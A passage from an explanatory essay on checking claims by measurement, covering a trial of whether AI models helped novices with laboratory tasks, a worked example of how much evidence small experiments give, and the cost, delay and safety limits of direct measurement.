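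| Team's planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% | 2.1 |
| Survey of forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% | 2.3 |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.8 |

The result clearly contradicts the forecast of how many people would succeed. If the true success rate with models had been 27%, four or fewer people in a group of 77 would succeed less than once in a million trials.

The trial provides much less evidence about whether models help. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Both expected ratios are inside that range. Hong and colleagues calculate that even if models had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

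Other results lean towards a modest benefit. Participants with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and generally got further through the steps. After seeing the data, the team added an analysis that combined the tasks. It estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes 1, which would mean no benefit.

One of these tasks also shows why researchers should fix the analysis in advance. Among all participants, 68.8% succeeded at it with models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Among those who attended at least 90% of the sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a difference that met the standard. A team that chose between these analyses afterwards could report whichever result it had expected. Hong and colleagues report both and treat the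 analysis of all participants as the main one.

The participants' opinions were a poor guide to the outcome. Over the weeks, participants without models became more convinced that models would have helped them, while those with models became less convinced that the models had helped.

### What two successes in twenty can overturn

Hong and colleagues' trial was large for its kind. Many experiments are much smaller, and one small experiment may not be enough to overturn a widely held belief, even if its result is accurate.

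Suppose 10% of people succeed at a task without help, and everyone, including every AI model, expects a new tool to raise this to 20%. In fact, the tool does nothing. An experimenter gives it to 20 people and two succeed, exactly the rate without help. The strength of this evidence is the probability of two successes if the tool is useless, divided by their probability if the tool doubles success:

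(0.1² × 0.9¹⁸) / (0.2² × 0.8¹⁸) ≈ 2.1

The experiment gave the right answer, but someone who began with the common belief, at odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the tool, should still favour it afterwards by 9 / 2.1, or about 4.3 to 1.

With 200 people and 20 successes, the success rate is the same, but the ratio of 2.1 is raised to the tenth power, which gives about 1,500 when calculated from the unrounded ratio. The same person should now put the odds that the tool is useless at about 170 to 1.

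The starting odds also matter. If a judge treated a hundred papers that all relied on one early experiment as independent confirmations, it might start at a million to one instead of 9 to 1, and even the larger experiment would not reverse its conclusion.

### Expensive, slow and unsafe measurements

Measurement takes far more time and money than asking another model. In the trial, 153 participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, for a total of about 22,600 hours in the laboratory. Even SciPredict, which only turned finished experiments into questions, cost $336,000 and took 7,380 hours of experts' time, or about 18 hours per question.

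A laboratory therefore has to choose what to measure. SciPredict suggests asking human experts which outcomes are predictable, since the models' confidence didn't indicate this. This would save money, but the experts were still wrong about a fifth of the outcomes they considered most predictable. Their ratings also wouldn't help with an error the experts share with the models, such as the handbook's melting point, because the experts would see no reason to measure it.

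The delay is a bigger problem when the subject changes quickly. Participants received GPT-5 in the sixth or seventh week of the eight-week trial and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. The results came out six months later, after companies had released stronger models. The trial is good evidence about models from mid-2025, but nobody can run a trial this long for every new model and have the results before the next release.

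Other questions would take too long to test directly. A manufacturer that wants to know how paint will look after 50 years can heat it for a few months instead, but the result is reliable only if heat does the same damage as time. Measuring rare events requires very large samples. To show with 95% confidence that a part fails less than once in 10,000 uses, an engineer needs about 30,000 uses without a failure.

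Some experiments would be too dangerous to run, so researchers use safer substitutes. Hong and colleagues chose tasks that stood in for a more worrying project, supplied the laboratory and materials, and simplified some of the work. A beginner who succeeded at the separate tasks might still be unable to complete a whole project alone, and a more determined person might succeed where the participants failed.

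An experiment on a substitute can show that a belief is wrong about that substitute, which another search or another model cannot do. Applying the result to the real question requires an argument that the two are similar enough, and models may share a mistake in that argument. When nobody can safely test the real question, a checker should record the claim as untested, even if every model and paper agrees with it.
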